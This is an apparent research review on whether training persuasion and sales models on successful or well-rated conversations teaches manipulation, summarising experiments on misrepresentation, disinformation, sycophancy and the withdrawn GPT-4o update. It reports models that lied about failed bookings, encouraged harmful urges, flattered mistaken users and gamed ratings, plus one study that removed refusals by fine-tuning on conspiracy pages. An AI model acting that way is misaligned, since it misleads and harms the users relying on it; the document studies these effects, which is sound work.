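The audit also did not isolate the effect of selecting conversations by customers' reactions, because it measured the combined behaviour of each model, its instructions and its filters. Both agents had instructions to state only facts from the shop's own data and to make only authorised offers. Software checked their statements about prices, discounts and policy before customers saw them. The company also instructed both agents not to use false urgency or similar tactics, and filtered their output for such tactics. Javo had the constraint examples as well, which could explain why it made fewer unsupported claims than the GPT-5.2 agent.

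Removing the constraint examples and testing the model again would show the effect of selection more clearly. Tannenbaum did this, but only on benchmarks. *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the selling test, in which a model tries to sell to simulated customers. Half of the selling score is a language model's rating of the progress towards a sale, and the other half is a second program's estimate of whether the customer intends to buy. The policy score comes from τ-bench, which tests whether an agent can complete customers' requests while following a shop's rules.

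| Version | Selling score, out of 10 | Policy tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 5.73 | 65% |
| Imitation only | 6.51 | 70% |
| Imitation and preference pairs, no constraint examples | 7.13 | 58% |
| Full training | 7.01 | 73% |

Without the constraint examples, the model sold slightly better but followed store policy much less closely. The gain in selling is too small to distinguish from chance, since the confidence interval for the full version runs from 6.87 to 7.15. The constraint examples therefore seem to have reduced simulated sales little, if at all.

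In the middle rows of the table, imitating human sellers raised the policy score from 65% to 70%, but the version that also learned from the preference pairs scored only 58%. If the imitation-only version had no constraint examples either, which Tannenbaum doesn't specify, the pairs would be the likely cause of the 12-point drop. Training a model towards whatever moved customers closer to a purchase would then have made it worse at following rules.

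That would still not amount to manipulation, because an agent can fail a policy task by changing the wrong order or stopping too early, as well as by granting a refund that the rules forbid. The selling score can't show whether the model manipulates, since a lie that persuades a simulated customer may raise it as much as good advice would. Tannenbaum did not check the constraint-free version for pressure or false claims, or test it with real customers.

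There are reasons to be cautious about the sales results. Because so few visitors chat, Tannenbaum had predicted that revenue per visitor would be only 1% to 4% higher with Javo than with the GPT-5.2 agent, but he reports a difference of 16.9%. He also reports that Javo raised revenue by 10.0% compared with no agent. Together, these figures would mean that the GPT-5.2 agent reduced the shops' revenue by about 6%, which he does not discuss. He also lists deviations from a "registered plan" although he does not claim to have registered the study. The results may still be right, but an outside team would need to repeat the trial before anyone could rely on the exact figures.

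### The missing comparison

A brief search found no experiment that trained one model on successful human conversations and another on randomly chosen ones, then counted manipulative tactics in both, though it may have missed one. Hong and colleagues came fairly close with their donation agents, but their comparison was with offline reinforcement learning, and they measured donations rather than manipulative tactics.

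Suitable records are fairly easy to find. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes a voice agent built from recordings of human sales calls, and *AI-Salesman* (2025) introduces a public dataset based on real telemarketing conversations. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) uses human calls for a different purpose. Its model learns when a salesperson should give up, which is nearly the opposite of learning to persist.

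The existing projects would need only small additions to test whether selecting by outcome teaches manipulation. The Zurich researchers could have fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o on random comments from the forum and compared single drafts from each copy, without a judge. Tannenbaum's company could train a version of Javo on the same 190,000 pairs after choosing the "preferred" turn in each at random. Both tests would need to use the models' unfiltered output, and simulated customers would be enough for a first attempt.

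For a common tactic, the experiment could be fairly small. In the first mattress example, selection raised the share of chats with pressure from 10% to 14.3%. About 900 test conversations with each model would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Rare tactics are much harder to study. If the rate of pressure rose from 0.05% of turns to 0.07%, a similar proportional increase, auditors would have to read about 235,000 turns from each model to have the same chance of detecting it.

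## What happened when the selected persuasion was written by machines?

At least three experiments have selected machine-written persuasion by its results, and their findings differ. In a simulated shop, two small models misrepresented products slightly more often after training on their own winning pitches. In political conversations with British adults, fine-tuning models on the most successful dialogues made them more accurate but no more persuasive. Choosing the most promising of 12 draft replies, by contrast, made the models more persuasive and less accurate. In the third experiment, researchers sorted arguments into better and worse by how readers' attitudes changed, and training on that ranking did not measurably increase persuasion.

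### What carries over to human conversations

Keeping only the successes multiplies each tactic's share by its lift, whether a person or a model wrote the text. But the starting mix of tactics differs. Developers train chat models to be honest and helpful before anyone asks them to sell, so the models may start out using fewer deceptive or pushy tactics than salespeople on commission.

Suppose false claims have a lift of 1.5. If sellers make them in 10% of chats, filtering raises the share to 15%. If a model makes them in 1% of its pitches, filtering raises the share to only 1.5%. That is five extra pitches in a thousand, which would be hard to detect in an experiment of that size. The ratio of the rates before and after selection is therefore a better guide to human data than the difference, though the ratio also depends on how the audience reacts and which other tactics are in the data.

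A model that trains on a random sample of its own writing should stay roughly the same. Comparing the model before and after it trains on selected samples of its own writing therefore comes close to isolating the effect of selection. The same comparison can't do this if the model trains on human conversations or on text that a different model wrote.

### Pitches that won over simulated customers

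In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about news articles.

For each product, a model wrote two pitches. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then simulated 20 customers with different personalities, each of whom had to buy one of the two products. The researchers kept only the pitch that most customers preferred, together with the reasoning the model had written before it. They then fine-tuned the model on the winners in a single round of rejection fine-tuning, with one pass over the data. They did the same for speeches and posts, with simulated voters and readers.

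The researchers then tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles and asked GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, to flag several kinds of bad behaviour. The models had instructions throughout to stay true to the source.

| Behaviour | Model | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | +6% |
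| Populist language in speeches | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | +6% |
| Disinformation in speeches | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | +6% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | +27% |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | +139% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | −15% |

Some of the relative changes are large because the starting rates are tiny. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation is an increase from about 9 to 15 flagged pitches out of 1,024. If each pitch is an independent draw, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in four. Llama's rise is between one and two pitches, which is smaller than the variation in grading. GPT-4o graded the output three times, and it flagged 18 of the untrained Llama's pitches once and 26 the other two times.

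The sales results also show little trade-off between selling and honesty. After training, Llama won 56.3% of contests against its untrained version, but its misrepresentation rate barely changed. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose more, but it won only 50.1% of contests, so it sold hardly any better than before.

In the abstract that El and Zou published with ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, the 6.3% increase in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing come from two different versions of Llama. Pairing them makes the trade-off look clearer. The version trained only on winning pitches gained 6.3 percentage points in its win rate, and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The other version, which also learned to predict the customers' comments on both pitches (a method called text feedback), gained 5.9 points, and its misrepresentation rose by 14.0%. The abstract's election figures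 likewise combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

### Is the rise in disinformation real?

Qwen's social media posts changed the most, with the number flagged rising from about 17 to 41, which is too large a rise to explain by chance alone. It is also more than one round of selection could produce even if the model copied the winners perfectly, because keeping one post in two can at most double a behaviour's share, and the share of flagged posts rose 2.4-fold.

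An unusually low starting rate may be part of the explanation. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. In that test, Qwen's rate before fine-tuning was 2.70% instead of 1.66%, although its instructions contained nothing about the audience. Fine-tuning may also have changed the model's writing in ways that the mix of behaviours in its training data doesn't account for.

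With the second audience, training on the winning posts reduced disinformation in both models, from 2.70% to 2.38% for Qwen and from 5.86% to 4.39% for Llama. Whether this training raises or lowers disinformation therefore depends on the model and on who judges the posts.

Two other results are more consistent. Averaged over both models and both audiences, training on the winners raised the share of speeches with populist language from 23.6% to 27.0%. This increase, about 140 speeches out of 4,096, is unlikely to be due to chance. Misrepresentation in sales rose from 1.70% to 1.95% on the same average. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the rate rose in all eight combinations of model, audience and training method. The eight results are not independent, because different training methods were compared against the same untrained model. Even so, together they are stronger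 evidence of a small real increase than any one of them alone.

The rise in populist language is good evidence that selection changes a model's rhetoric, but much weaker evidence that it makes a model deceive people. The grader looked for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which a candidate may sincerely mean.

### Simulated customers and machine graders

Simulated customers in these experiments had little chance of punishing a lie. In one example, either Llama or Qwen described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, though the product description didn't mention that material. The customers read only the two competing pitches, so they couldn't check the claim against the description, and they couldn't return the case afterwards. They also had to buy something, so a pushy pitch could lose to its rival but couldn't make a customer leave without buying, as it could in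 a real shop.

The customers' personalities came from a dataset of character profiles, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. GPT-4o-mini played all 20 customers, so they probably shared many of its preferences. El and Zou cite research in which language models accurately predicted the results of social science experiments, but they also cite warnings that simulated people can misrepresent real ones. They suggest that real users might know enough to reject fabricated information, which would reduce the harm.

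There is direct evidence that models are poor substitutes for human readers of persuasive arguments. In 2024, Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to automate their own persuasion study and found that models' scores did not match human judgements well. They suspected that models favour their own arguments or are too easily persuaded by whatever they read.

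The graders have problems too. To detect disinformation, GPT-4o checked only whether a text contained numbers that were missing from the source. This check would flag a correct figure drawn from the model's training data and miss a false statement without numbers. For sales pitches, the grader checked whether the pitch recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive conduct, which only indirectly measures whether the pitch itself deceived anyone.

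People checked the grader on 20 examples for each behaviour. For misrepresentation, it flagged eight of ten dishonest pitches and none of ten honest ones. Ten honest pitches are too few to check the grader for such a rare behaviour. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of honest pitches, those errors could account for the untrained Qwen's entire misrepresentation rate, and a check of ten would find no errors about 90% of the time.

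### Successful dialogues with real people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models persuade people. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to persuade participants of a position, and they rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted about something else, such as cats and dogs.

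Hackenburg and colleagues used the first experiment's conversations in two ways to make later models more persuasive. One was outcome filtering, which their supplement describes. They first dropped the conversations of six weak models, then predicted each participant's final opinion from that person's initial opinion, the issue, and characteristics such as age, education and ideology. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction, and fine-tuned two Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, on 9,270 of them.

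Unlike the mattress firm's filter, this one accounts for some people being easier to persuade, though luck and unrecorded differences between people can still distort it.

The other method used a reward model, which the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would eventually move. At each turn the persuading model drafted 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This selection did not change the persuading model itself.

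| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the most persuasive dialogues | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Choosing among 12 replies with a reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |

Without either method, the two Llama models moved people by 7.3 points on average. The reward model therefore made them about a third more persuasive. Fine-tuning probably added no more than about 0.7 points, given the uncertainty in the estimate.

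A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers. Unlike El and Zou's check for missing numbers, these ratings measure whether claims were true.

### Why fine-tuning on successes improved accuracy

The gain in accuracy doesn't show that selecting successful conversations makes a model more honest, because it could equally come from copying a more accurate writer. Judging by the number of participants who talked to each model, GPT-4o took part in about three-quarters of the conversations eligible for selection. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the version of GPT-4o they used in that experiment was more accurate than OpenAI's larger GPT-4.5, which was no more accurate than the smaller Llama. Training Llama on GPT-4o's conversations might have improved its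 accuracy however the researchers had chosen them.

To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed to fine-tune another copy of each Llama model on 9,270 eligible conversations chosen at random. The filter might even have reduced accuracy, while copying GPT-4o increased it by more.

The result for the reward model is easier to interpret because a single model wrote all 12 drafts, and the comparison group talked to that model without the extra selection. The 2.22-point fall in accuracy is therefore good evidence that selecting replies for predicted persuasiveness can make a model slightly less truthful.

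### More claims, and more false ones

The reward model seems to have given higher scores to replies with more information. Using it increased the number of checkable claims by 1.15 per conversation. In a separate part of the experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned models to one of eight persuasion strategies. Providing facts and evidence was the most effective, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to moral values did worse than facts.

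The extra information was often less reliable. When a newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model that has to produce many facts quickly may run out of ones it knows and start guessing, in which case dishonesty would be a side effect of trying to sound well informed.

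Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, based on the persuading model, its training and its instructions. These contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. Multiplying the averages gives roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation rather than one. A developer who selected training examples from a mixture of models and instructions could therefore end up with many more false claims than one who selected among drafts by a single model.

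The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. For one group of participants, the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts, this reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.51 points and persuasion by 0.73 points. The fall in persuasion was not statistically significant, and its uncertainty range includes a gain of at most about 0.3 points.

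However, the instruction to fabricate barely changed what the model did. At ten claims per conversation, a fall of 2.51 points means about one extra false claim every four conversations. The test shows that this small increase did not help much, but not what a conversation full of plausible lies would do.

A broader comparison gave a similar result. Across combinations of model and instructions in the third experiment, each extra claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, but each extra inaccurate claim was associated with almost none. In the other experiments, inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. These are correlations between groups, so something other than accuracy may explain them. Still, if false claims add no persuasion, a filter that could reward accurate information separately would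 lose little persuasion by removing them.

### A dataset of human and Claude arguments

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, a 2024 Anthropic study, found something different about fabrication. Anthropic also published a dataset with the study, which other researchers have since used for training. The study covers 56 claims about 28 emerging issues, such as whether governments should regulate emotional AI companions. The researchers chose issues on which people were unlikely to have firm opinions.

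For each claim, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words, with a bonus offered to the most persuasive author. Five Claude models also wrote arguments for each claim, under four sets of instructions. One set asked for a compelling case, another for the techniques of an expert writer and a third for logical reasoning. The fourth allowed the model to invent facts, statistics and sources. If each model wrote one argument per claim under each set of instructions, the dataset contains 168 human arguments and 1,120 machine-written ones, including 280 for which invention was allowed.

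Three readers rated their support for the claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading each argument. Human arguments scored highest on average, but the difference from Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model, was not statistically significant. Among the arguments written by models, those written under the instruction that allowed them to make things up were the most persuasive overall.

The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the fabrication test with Llama. In the Llama test, both groups talked to a model set up to use as many facts as possible. The Anthropic study compared permission to invent evidence with instructions that did not emphasize facts, including one that called for emotional appeals. Invented evidence may persuade better than emotional language and about as well as real evidence. Readers in the Anthropic study also saw short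 written arguments on unfamiliar subjects and could not question the writer.

### Preference pairs from measured attitude change

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, used the Anthropic dataset to train a model in stages. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already been modified to refuse fewer requests. It still sometimes refused to make texts more persuasive, so they first fine-tuned it on web pages about conspiracy theories, which made it comply.

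They then fine-tuned the model on claims and arguments from the dataset, whether or not the arguments had changed anyone's mind. Finally, they paired arguments for the same claim when their measured effects on readers differed by more than two points on the rating scale, and used preference optimisation to train the model towards the more effective argument in each pair.

The researchers randomly assigned 835 people in the United States to five groups. Each person read short texts on ten political issues and rated their agreement before and after each one. Except in the control group, the texts used personal details such as the reader's age, political leaning and values.

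| Source of the texts | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral statement of the claim | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| The same model after fine-tuning on arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model after preference optimisation | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Fine-tuning on arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Preference optimisation added only 0.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With about 175 people in each of the two groups, the experiment can't rule out a benefit of up to roughly 0.24 standard deviations, so it does not show that selection by attitude change is useless.

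The preference pairs may have been poor training material. Most readers in the Anthropic study moved by one point or not at all, so two arguments could differ by more than two points only if at least one reader reacted unusually. If Dalmiere and colleagues compared individual ratings, as their description suggests, many "winning" arguments may have won because their reader was easy to persuade. They suggest that little was left to learn from the dataset after the earlier fine-tuning, since both stages used the same arguments.

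They did not measure accuracy, which is unfortunate because their training data probably included hundreds of arguments written under the instruction that allowed invention. A model could have learned to make up statistics at either stage, and the results would not show it.

The measure of persuasion may also be unreliable. GPT-4's personalised arguments moved readers no further than a single sentence restating the claim, whereas in the British experiments a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by about six points out of 100 compared with a control group. Different issues and readers might explain the difference, but so might a problem with the texts or the scale.

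### Why do the results disagree?

Separating the effect of selection from that of other training resolves some of the disagreement. Dalmiere and colleagues found a clear gain from fine-tuning on arguments not selected by outcome. Their starting model had just trained on conspiracy websites, so it may have needed practice in writing arguments of any kind. The Llama models in the British experiments were already competent at conversation, and fine-tuning on successful dialogues made them little or no more persuasive. In both experiments with human audiences, training a model on outcome-selected text produced no detectable gain in persuasion. The only form of selection that produced one was using a reward model to choose among drafts.

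Several explanations could account for that difference and for the mixed results on honesty.

| Possible explanation | Did anyone test it? |
|---|---|
| Stronger selection has a larger effect | No. The methods differed in other ways too |
| More rounds of selection have a larger effect | No. None of the experiments repeated the training on new successes |
| Copying a more accurate model hides the filter's effect | No. This needs a model trained on randomly chosen dialogues |
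| Selecting for persuasion favours replies with more claims | Partly. The reward model increased claims, and randomly assigned instructions to use facts increased persuasion |
| False claims are themselves persuasive | Yes, but with only a small increase in false claims |
| The effect depends on the audience | Yes, with two simulated audiences but no human one |
| Individual ratings are too noisy to train on | No |

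The strength of selection could differ greatly between methods. Suppose a habit appears in 5% of a model's texts and always wins. Keeping the better of two texts, as El and Zou did, would raise its share to just under 10%. Keeping the best quarter of dialogues would raise it to 20%, and choosing the best of 12 drafts would raise it to 46%. The reward model made that last kind of choice again at every turn.

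But a strong filter is only as good as its measure of success, and a single participant's change of opinion depends heavily on their mood and attention. A reward model learns from tens of thousands of conversations, so it can average out much of this variation and find the features that persuade people in general. That may be why it made replies more persuasive when imitating the top quarter did not. Researchers could test this by using the same reward model to pick the training dialogues, then fine-tuning one model on those and another on a random set.

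The effect of selection also depends on how varied the drafts are. When Hackenburg and colleagues used the reward model with large commercial models such as GPT-4.5, it added only 0.63 points of persuasion on average. They think those models may write more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose between. This fits the mathematics of repeated selection, in which the guaranteed gain shrinks as outputs become more alike. Human salespeople probably vary more than drafts from a single model, so a filter on human chats might have more to choose from, both good and bad.

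The most important untested explanation is the number of rounds. All of these experiments trained on selected text at most once, while a firm could regularly retrain its sales model on its latest successes. A rise from 1.70% to 1.95% would matter more over many rounds than in one, because the same ratio repeated ten times would take the rate to almost 7%. That calculation assumes the small increase is real and that customers never learn to distrust the pitches.

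The measures of honesty are also limited mostly to false or unsupported claims. None of the experiments counted how often a model flattered people or kept pressing after a refusal, so a filter could make a model pushier without changing its measured accuracy.

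## Does selecting for positive reactions teach flattery?

Training a model repeatedly on the replies that users like best can teach it to flatter them, and in experiments with simulated users it also taught models to lie. There is much weaker evidence that training a model once to imitate well-rated human conversations has these effects. Raters usually prefer agreement only slightly, and on Reddit the more popular of two human replies was hardly more flattering than the other.

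### What a rating records

A thumbs-up, a five-star score or a warm reply records how a person felt at that moment. People tend to enjoy hearing that they are right, so flattery can earn a good rating, and a customer who rates a sales chat as it ends hasn't yet used the product. A sale, by contrast, costs the customer money, and the firm can check later whether the customer kept the product.

Suppose 1,000 of the mattress firm's customers have bad backs and say they want the softest model, which won't suit them. Sellers praise the choice in half of these chats and advise against it in the other half. If 60% of the praised customers give the chat five stars, compared with 40% of the others, praise appears in 60% of the five-star chats. If both groups buy equally often, praise appears in 50% of the chats that lead to a sale. If 30% of the praised buyers then return the mattress, compared with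 5% of the others, praise appears in 42% of the chats that lead to a sale without a return. A model trained on the selected chats could therefore learn more flattery than the sellers used, the same amount, or less, depending on which outcome the firm selects for.

Pressure may well lower ratings, even when it produces a sale. A customer who gives in to a false deadline may resent the chat and rate it badly. A firm that switched to selecting chats by ratings instead of sales might therefore get a model that is less pushy and more flattering.

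Who gives the rating also matters, because the customer in the chat wants to be right, while a paid reviewer or a passing reader has no stake in whether the customer is.

### The 2023 finding

Much of the concern about ratings and flattery goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five praised an argument more when the user said they liked it, and they often gave up correct answers when the user expressed doubt. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

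To test whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, and the researchers used a regression to estimate how each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of being chosen. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen.

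Another test used 266 cases in which a user stated a misconception and asked for comments. Claude 2's reward model scored a convincing, agreeable reply above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure overstates the reward model's bias towards flattery. Each agreeable reply was the best of 4,096 drafts, chosen using a different reward model, while the bare corrections gave no details. The reward model being tested may have scored the agreeable replies higher because they were more detailed. The comparison with corrections that included an explanation is fairer, although there too only the agreeable replies were selected from 4,096 drafts.

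Crowd workers usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, and they weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs. Those users might have been more pleased to see their beliefs confirmed, so their own ratings could favour flattery more than this test suggests.

Using the reward model to improve replies had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 drafts, the chosen replies gave in to users' wrong answers less often. But during its reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly gave biased praise and repeated users' mistakes. The reward model rewarded many qualities besides agreement.

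### How strongly do raters prefer agreement?

Agreement isn't always flattery, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), therefore used a language model to judge both how agreeable a reply was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched those of human reviewers in about 92% of test cases. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable reply. In the remaining pairs, both replies were equally agreeable.

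| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred reply more agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site that compares models | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Much of this preference for agreement was harmless. When users made correct factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When they made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters were judging replies to their own messages, which may be why they favoured agreement so strongly when they were wrong. But the three datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so this comparison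 can't isolate the effect of having a stake in the answer.

Reward models vary even more than raters. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five on questions where they had initially scored the correct answer highest. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a school maths problem, the reward models scored that answer highest 25% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. On PlausibleQA, another question set, the range was 12% to 58%.

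A slight preference for agreement can have a small or large effect on a model, depending on the training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that when raters favour replies that affirm a user's mistaken view, the learned reward favours agreement too, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can then amplify the model's tendency to agree. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable of two replies won about 59% of the time. Suppose the same rate holds when the user is mistaken, and that a model agrees with mistaken users 10% of the time.

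If a developer samples two drafts per question, keeps the one that raters prefer and fine-tunes the model on the winners once, the model will agree 11.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning can go much further. Reward models usually treat the logarithm of the odds of winning as the difference in reward. With a penalty of strength β for departing from the original model, the best achievable policy then multiplies the odds of agreeing by

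(0.59 / 0.41)^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, the odds grow about 38-fold, and the model agrees with mistaken users 81% of the time. This assumes raters reward only agreement. In practice they also reward accuracy, which can cancel or reverse the effect, as in some of Sharma and colleagues' tests.

### What flattery does to the person rating it

Flattery can earn better ratings while leaving people with worse judgement, according to experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also picked 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by users the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with those users 51% of the time.

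In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version that endorsed their actions or one that didn't. After eight rounds of messages, people with the flattering version rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the replies 9% higher and their own likelihood of returning 13% higher.

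If a developer kept only the best-rated of these conversations, a larger share of the training data would be conversations that had made people less willing to apologise. But the quality ratings differed by only about half a point on a seven-point scale, so many of the honest conversations would also pass the filter. Cheng and colleagues also didn't test a neutral chatbot. Some of the difference may come from people's dislike of disapproval, in which case a tactful reply that took no side might have scored nearly as well as flattery.

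In a separate experiment, participants trusted a reply that praised them less when the researchers attributed it to an AI, but it affected their judgement just as much.

### Training on simulated users' ratings

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a developer optimises a model directly for user ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their tests. They then trained it with simulated users in four settings.

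| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or violence | To encourage the urge and leave out the consequences |
| Booking help | No mention that the booking had failed | To confirm bookings that didn't exist, or to talk users out of booking |
| Advice on harmful actions | A pleasant experience after taking the action | To play down the risks so that users would go ahead |
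| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The booking assistant shows how an immediate rating can reward a lie. The booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users gave poor ratings when the model reported the error and good ones when it said the booking had gone through. A real traveller would discover the lie at the airport, long after rating the chat. When the model didn't lie outright, it sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

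In each round, the researchers collected conversations and trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which made replies from the best-rated conversations more likely and replies from the worst-rated ones less likely. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

The most useful result on outcome filtering comes from an earlier version of the experiment, in which Williams and colleagues dropped the badly rated conversations and used supervised fine-tuning on the best-rated ones, as the mattress firm does with its sales. The results were similar, although training was slower and less reliable. A model can therefore learn to manipulate simulated users even when it trains only on well-rated conversations.

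But this method still repeated the selection on the model's own replies. Under the researchers' settings, one conversation in 16 passes the filter, so a trick that appeared in one reply in 1,000 and always passed could reach 1.6% of replies after one round and about 26% after two. A single pass over human chats would stop at 1.6%.

Language models also played the users, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of the feedback was unrealistic, especially in the setting on harmful actions. They argue that the problem could arise even if few real users behave this way, because their models learned to single out the 2% who rewarded harmful replies. The models could do this even when the users' descriptions didn't call them gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy mostly failed to detect the problem, and when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the trained model scored the same as the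 original.

Williams and colleagues cite an experiment with human evaluators by Wen and colleagues (2024). After reinforcement learning on human feedback, models became better at convincing the evaluators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right. The stakes were lower than in therapy conversations, but the result doesn't depend on simulated raters.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. In about one in 1,300, the assistant's replies had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming that strangers were spying on them. Sycophantic validation was the most common cause. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual in conversations flagged as potentially disempowering, so filtering by thumbs-up would make such conversations more common in the training data. However, the link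 with ratings is a correlation. People seeking confirmation may both draw out flattery and give generous ratings.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

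OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the company's mistake. The update added a reward signal to the model's reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. It adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

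The update also changed how the model handled memory and recent information. OpenAI described its assessment as preliminary and did not report any tests that removed one change at a time, so we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

User reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update based on the users' reactions. The company had therefore selected by positive reactions twice, first among replies during training and then between versions of the model.

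OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That change is similar to the mattress firm waiting to see which customers return their purchases.

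### Can models learn flattery without ratings?

If ratings were the main cause of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic when developers start training them on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), using three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The table averages the results over the three models.

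| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flatters the user when giving personal advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

These base models, trained only to continue text, were already quite sycophantic. Supervised fine-tuning, which is plain imitation, made them much more flattering when giving advice, while preference training barely changed this. An earlier paper, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), similarly found that fine-tuning Google's PaLM models to follow instructions made them repeat users' opinions more often.

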